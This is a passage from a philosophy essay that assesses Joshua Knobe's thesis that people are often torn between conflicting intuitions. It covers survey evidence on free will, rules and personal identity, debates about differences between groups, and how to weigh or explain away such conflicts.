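On the first difference, Knobe's reason is that the test is meant to measure what people do when two mental processes conflict. If high scorers settle the conflict differently because they reflect more, we might expect answers to shift when researchers get people to reflect. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tried this with four well-known cases or pairs of cases about knowledge and reference. They made some participants wait before answering, gave some a financial incentive, asked some for reasons and primed some to think analytically. "Nothing mattered," they write. None of the cases was about free will, and reflection could have moved equal numbers of people in opposite directions. But the result makes it less likely that people with conflicting intuitions generally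 choose different answers because some think harder than others.

On the second difference, Knobe cites research suggesting that people who would sacrifice one person still feel some pull against doing so. That is a good reason to doubt that men lack the intuition. But men could have a weaker form of it, since the evidence Cushman describes suggests that its strength varies from person to person.

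The third difference can also be read both ways. Hannikainen and colleagues trace the variation between countries to how much people's moral appraisals affected their judgements about the rule. Perhaps people everywhere feel that a blameless driver hasn't really broken the law, and people in some countries set that feeling aside more readily. Legal experts seem to do something like this, since they were more inclined than laypeople to disregard their moral evaluations. Or perhaps a driver's innocence produces a weaker intuition in some countries than in others. Asking people in several countries to rate the two pulls separately would help to decide between these readings.

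For all three differences, then, it is plausible that both groups have both intuitions, but not that the intuitions are equally strong in each group.

Knobe also describes a case where one group may lack an intuition altogether. In a 2023 study, John Protzko and colleagues asked whether a person's obligations go with the body or the brain when two people's brains are swapped. For instance, if Ann and Beth swap brains, who must repay Ann's loan, the person with Ann's body or the person with Ann's brain? Participants with less education were more inclined to say that obligations follow the body. Knobe suggests that some of them may not know enough about what brains do to have the intuition that obligations follow the brain.

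This is only one explanation of a correlation, and Knobe allows that conflicting intuitions might explain it instead. Researchers could check by adding to the story that memories and character depend on the brain. If the gap between the groups closed and the less educated participants reported a new pull towards "brain", they had probably lacked that intuition originally rather than overruled it.

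### Whether similar percentages mean stable intuitions

Groups often give similar answers. In the free-will survey, the split over Bill was much the same in every region of the world. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) took results like this to show that intuitions hardly vary between groups.

Jonathan Weinberg, a philosopher who has long criticised the use of intuitions, objected in correspondence that something must make some people say yes and others no. Suppose that half the people in every country have a certain trait, and that 90% of those with the trait say Bill acted freely, compared with 4% of those without it. Then 47% of people in every country will say he acted freely. The answers would be stable across countries but vary enormously with a trait that researchers have not yet found.

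Knobe accepts the objection and now gives a different account of stability. If nearly everyone has both intuitions about Bill, then people share the same intuitions even though half say yes and half say no. Finding the trait that predicts their answers would tell us how people choose between the two intuitions, but there need not be any groups of people whose intuitions differ.

This is a good answer, but it works only if nearly everyone has conflicting intuitions. In Dranseika's ship studies, only a little over half of the participants chose "both". If many of the others had only one intuition, Weinberg can ask how they differ from people who have both. He can also ask what affects the strength of each intuition, since a trait that doubles the strength of one would make intuitions unstable in an ordinary sense.

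### The threat from group differences

Stich and Machery think that differences in intuition between groups may pose a serious challenge to familiar philosophical methods. A philosopher who rejects a theory because it conflicts with an intuition about a case assumes that the intuition is a guide to the truth. If people with a different upbringing have the opposite intuition, it is hard to see why the philosopher's should be the better guide.

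Stich, Machery and their colleagues list 100 studies that report differences in intuitions by culture, gender, age, personality and other traits. The studies had over 40 million participants, or about 93,000 without the three largest. The list shows that differences are not confined to one or two topics. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers were looking for studies that had found them. It also leaves out the size of the differences, some of which are small.

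The list includes the rowboat survey, which Rose and colleagues took as evidence that people everywhere are ambivalent. People could be torn everywhere and still tend to choose different boats in different places.

Stich and Machery add that professional philosophers may have unusual intuitions. They cite two studies by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, which compared philosophers with other academics and with laypeople. Philosophers differed from both groups in their judgments about whether characters in two kinds of story had knowledge. Starmans and Friedman suggest that philosophical training might create an "echo chamber" of intuitions.

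Knobe replies in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that studies can find differences and surprising similarities at once. When researchers repeated Tobia's work on personal identity in six cultures, people in five of them were clearly more likely to say that someone had become a different person if he had changed for the worse. The sixth showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. But this similarity is in how people respond to a change in the story, so people in one culture could still be much more willing than people in another to say that the original person was gone.

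No one appears to have published a reply to Knobe's 2026 paper by early December of that year, but a worry that Stich and Machery raised in answer to earlier work can be adapted to the new thesis. Suppose that people everywhere have the same two conflicting intuitions, and that culture or training influences which one they accept. A philosopher who has both may settle the conflict in the way their own culture or profession favours. That influence would then threaten the philosopher's conclusion, even though it didn't affect the initial intuitions. Knobe could answer that philosophers settle conflicts by argument, not by habit, but somebody would need to show that their arguments don't just support the answer they were trained to prefer.

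### Whether it matters which answer is more popular

The first of Knobe's three tentative lessons from the thesis is that survey percentages generally have no deep philosophical significance. Suppose you conclude, after years of thinking about a case, that A is correct, and then learn that 79% of participants chose B. You might have to reconsider your starting points if their intuitions differed from yours, but if they had the same two intuitions as you, they spent only a few seconds on the same problem, so their choice gives you little reason to reconsider.

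This seems right for a case where nearly everyone is torn to about the same degree, but it doesn't apply to every case in which answers split. When people rated each view about vision separately, most favored one view, so the percentages in that case may well reflect how many people have each intuition.

The percentages may also be evidence of how strong the intuitions are. If popular answers attract even people who reject them, as the abstract Bauer posted suggests, B probably appeals to many of those who chose A. A philosopher who defends A should want to know this about people's starting points.

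The point about a few seconds' thought is also weaker than it sounds, because Kneer and colleagues found that making people think more carefully didn't change their answers. But they tested only ordinary care and effort, which is far less than years of argument. Hannikainen and Knobe began a survey of philosophers in July, and Bauer notes that participants see afterwards how philosophers and non-philosophers answered. Asking participants whether they then wanted to change their own answers could show how much weight philosophers give to the percentages.

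### Whether both answers could be true

Second, conflict might support theories on which both answers are true. One such theory is the dual character account, on which a word has two related senses. Another is contextualism, on which the truth of what someone says depends on the context. "She violated the rule" might be true in a court that applies the wording strictly, but false when her neighbours discuss whether she did anything the town cares about.

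Knobe starts by supposing that some people have intuition A, others have intuition B and almost nobody has both. The claim that A and B are not both true would then fit nearly everyone's intuitions. But if most people have both, any theory that rejects either one goes against most people's intuitions, so only a theory that accepts both could fit them.

But Knobe points out that people may also have the intuition that A and B can't both be true. Suppose everyone has all three intuitions. A theory that accepts A and rejects B keeps two of them, and so does a theory that accepts both A and B and rejects the third. Fit with intuitions then gives no reason to prefer the second theory. The argument for accepting both works only where people are willing to accept A and B together. They may be willing to do that for rules, but well over half of those who accepted both views of vision said the opposed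 statements were incompatible.

Even where people are willing, they could be wrong. Someone still has to work out a theory of rules that makes both answers about the singer true, and say whether the town may fine her.

### Conflict as a sign of an important problem

The third lesson applies even if one of the intuitions must be false. Philosophers often argue that there is a problem in the following way:

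1. Intuitively, *p*.
2. Intuitively, *q*.
3. *p* and *q* can't both be true.
4. Therefore, there is a problem.

The argument requires that *p* and *q* be intuitive, not that either be true. If only one philosopher found both intuitive, we could dismiss the problem as that philosopher's quirk. Knobe thinks we should consider the problem more important if most people are torn, especially if the conflict comes from something fundamental in how humans think.

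This is a convincing answer to the charge of quirkiness, but a doubtful measure of importance. Many people may be torn about Linda the bank teller even after someone explains the answer, and the conflict may come from something fundamental in human thinking. That is an important finding for psychologists, but it doesn't leave us with a deep problem about probability, because we know that a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. Conversely, Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves was a serious problem for mathematics, although most people have never had an intuition about sets.

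The problem about Bill is harder than the one about Linda because we have no agreed proof to settle it. So it is best to treat widespread conflict as a reason to look for a problem. The problem's importance depends on what we find when we try to give up *p* or *q*.

### Whether such intuitions can be evidence

Cappelen, in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, rejects an assumption behind much of this dispute, that philosophers characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence. If he is right, surveys can't undermine a method that philosophers don't use, and Knobe's numbered argument would need different premises. A philosopher would have to say that there are good reasons for *p* and good reasons for *q*, whether or not anyone finds them intuitive. The best work on legal rules may well proceed that way. But in Knobe's account of the singer, the two intuitions came before any arguments,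 and someone in that position needs to know whether to trust the intuitions.

A sceptic might say that someone with both intuitions about the singer should trust neither. If the two answers really are contrary, at least one is false, so the person has been misled at least once. This difficulty isn't special to Knobe's thesis. As Knobe noted in 2021, if about half of a sample gives each answer about free will, about half must be wrong, however the split arose.

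A process can also be wrong about one case and still be reliable in general. Suppose two processes judge 100 cases in which someone may have violated a rule, one by the rule's text and the other by its purpose. They agree about 95 of the cases, including a neighbour who plays the drums at midnight, and are right about all 95. Of the other five, the first process is right about three and the second about two, so overall they are right 98% and 97% of the time. The sceptic can reply that philosophers mostly argue about the other five, where neither process does much better than a coin toss. I think the sceptic is right to focus on these cases, because being right about drummers doesn't show which process to trust about the singer.

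### What to do about a conflict

Someone who finds they have both intuitions could try to explain one away. Knobe describes researchers who argue that compatibilist intuitions come from an error, and others who argue that incompatibilist ones do. For example, a reader who feels that Bill acted freely might realise they had been imagining that he could easily have changed his mind, which the story rules out. That would give them a good reason to discount the intuition. The explanation has to show that the mental process behind one intuition goes wrong in this case and that the process behind the other doesn't. Identifying the process behind an intuition isn't enough, because both intuitions came from some process.

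If neither intuition can be explained away, the person could weigh them. In principle, this depends on how often each intuition occurs when it is true and when it is false. Suppose that the intuition "she violated the rule" is three times as common in cases of real violation as in other cases, and that the intuition "she did not" is half as common in cases of real violation as in others. If the two intuitions arise independently and the odds of a violation were even to begin with, then for someone who has both:

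odds of a violation = 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

That is a probability of 60%. But the only lists of real violations against which to check the intuitions were themselves made by using intuitions. The strength of an intuition can't replace an independent list, since the urn with eight red balls remains compelling to people who know that it gives them a worse chance.

Suspending judgement is then often the sensible response to a purely theoretical question. A philosopher doesn't have to decide which boat is Drifter, but a judge in the singer's town has to fine her or let her off. The judge might follow the wording of rules so that people can predict what the court will do. The participants in the coordination game may have had a similar reason. Predictability is a reason to decide cases this way, but it isn't evidence that either intuition is true, and the judge may still have both.
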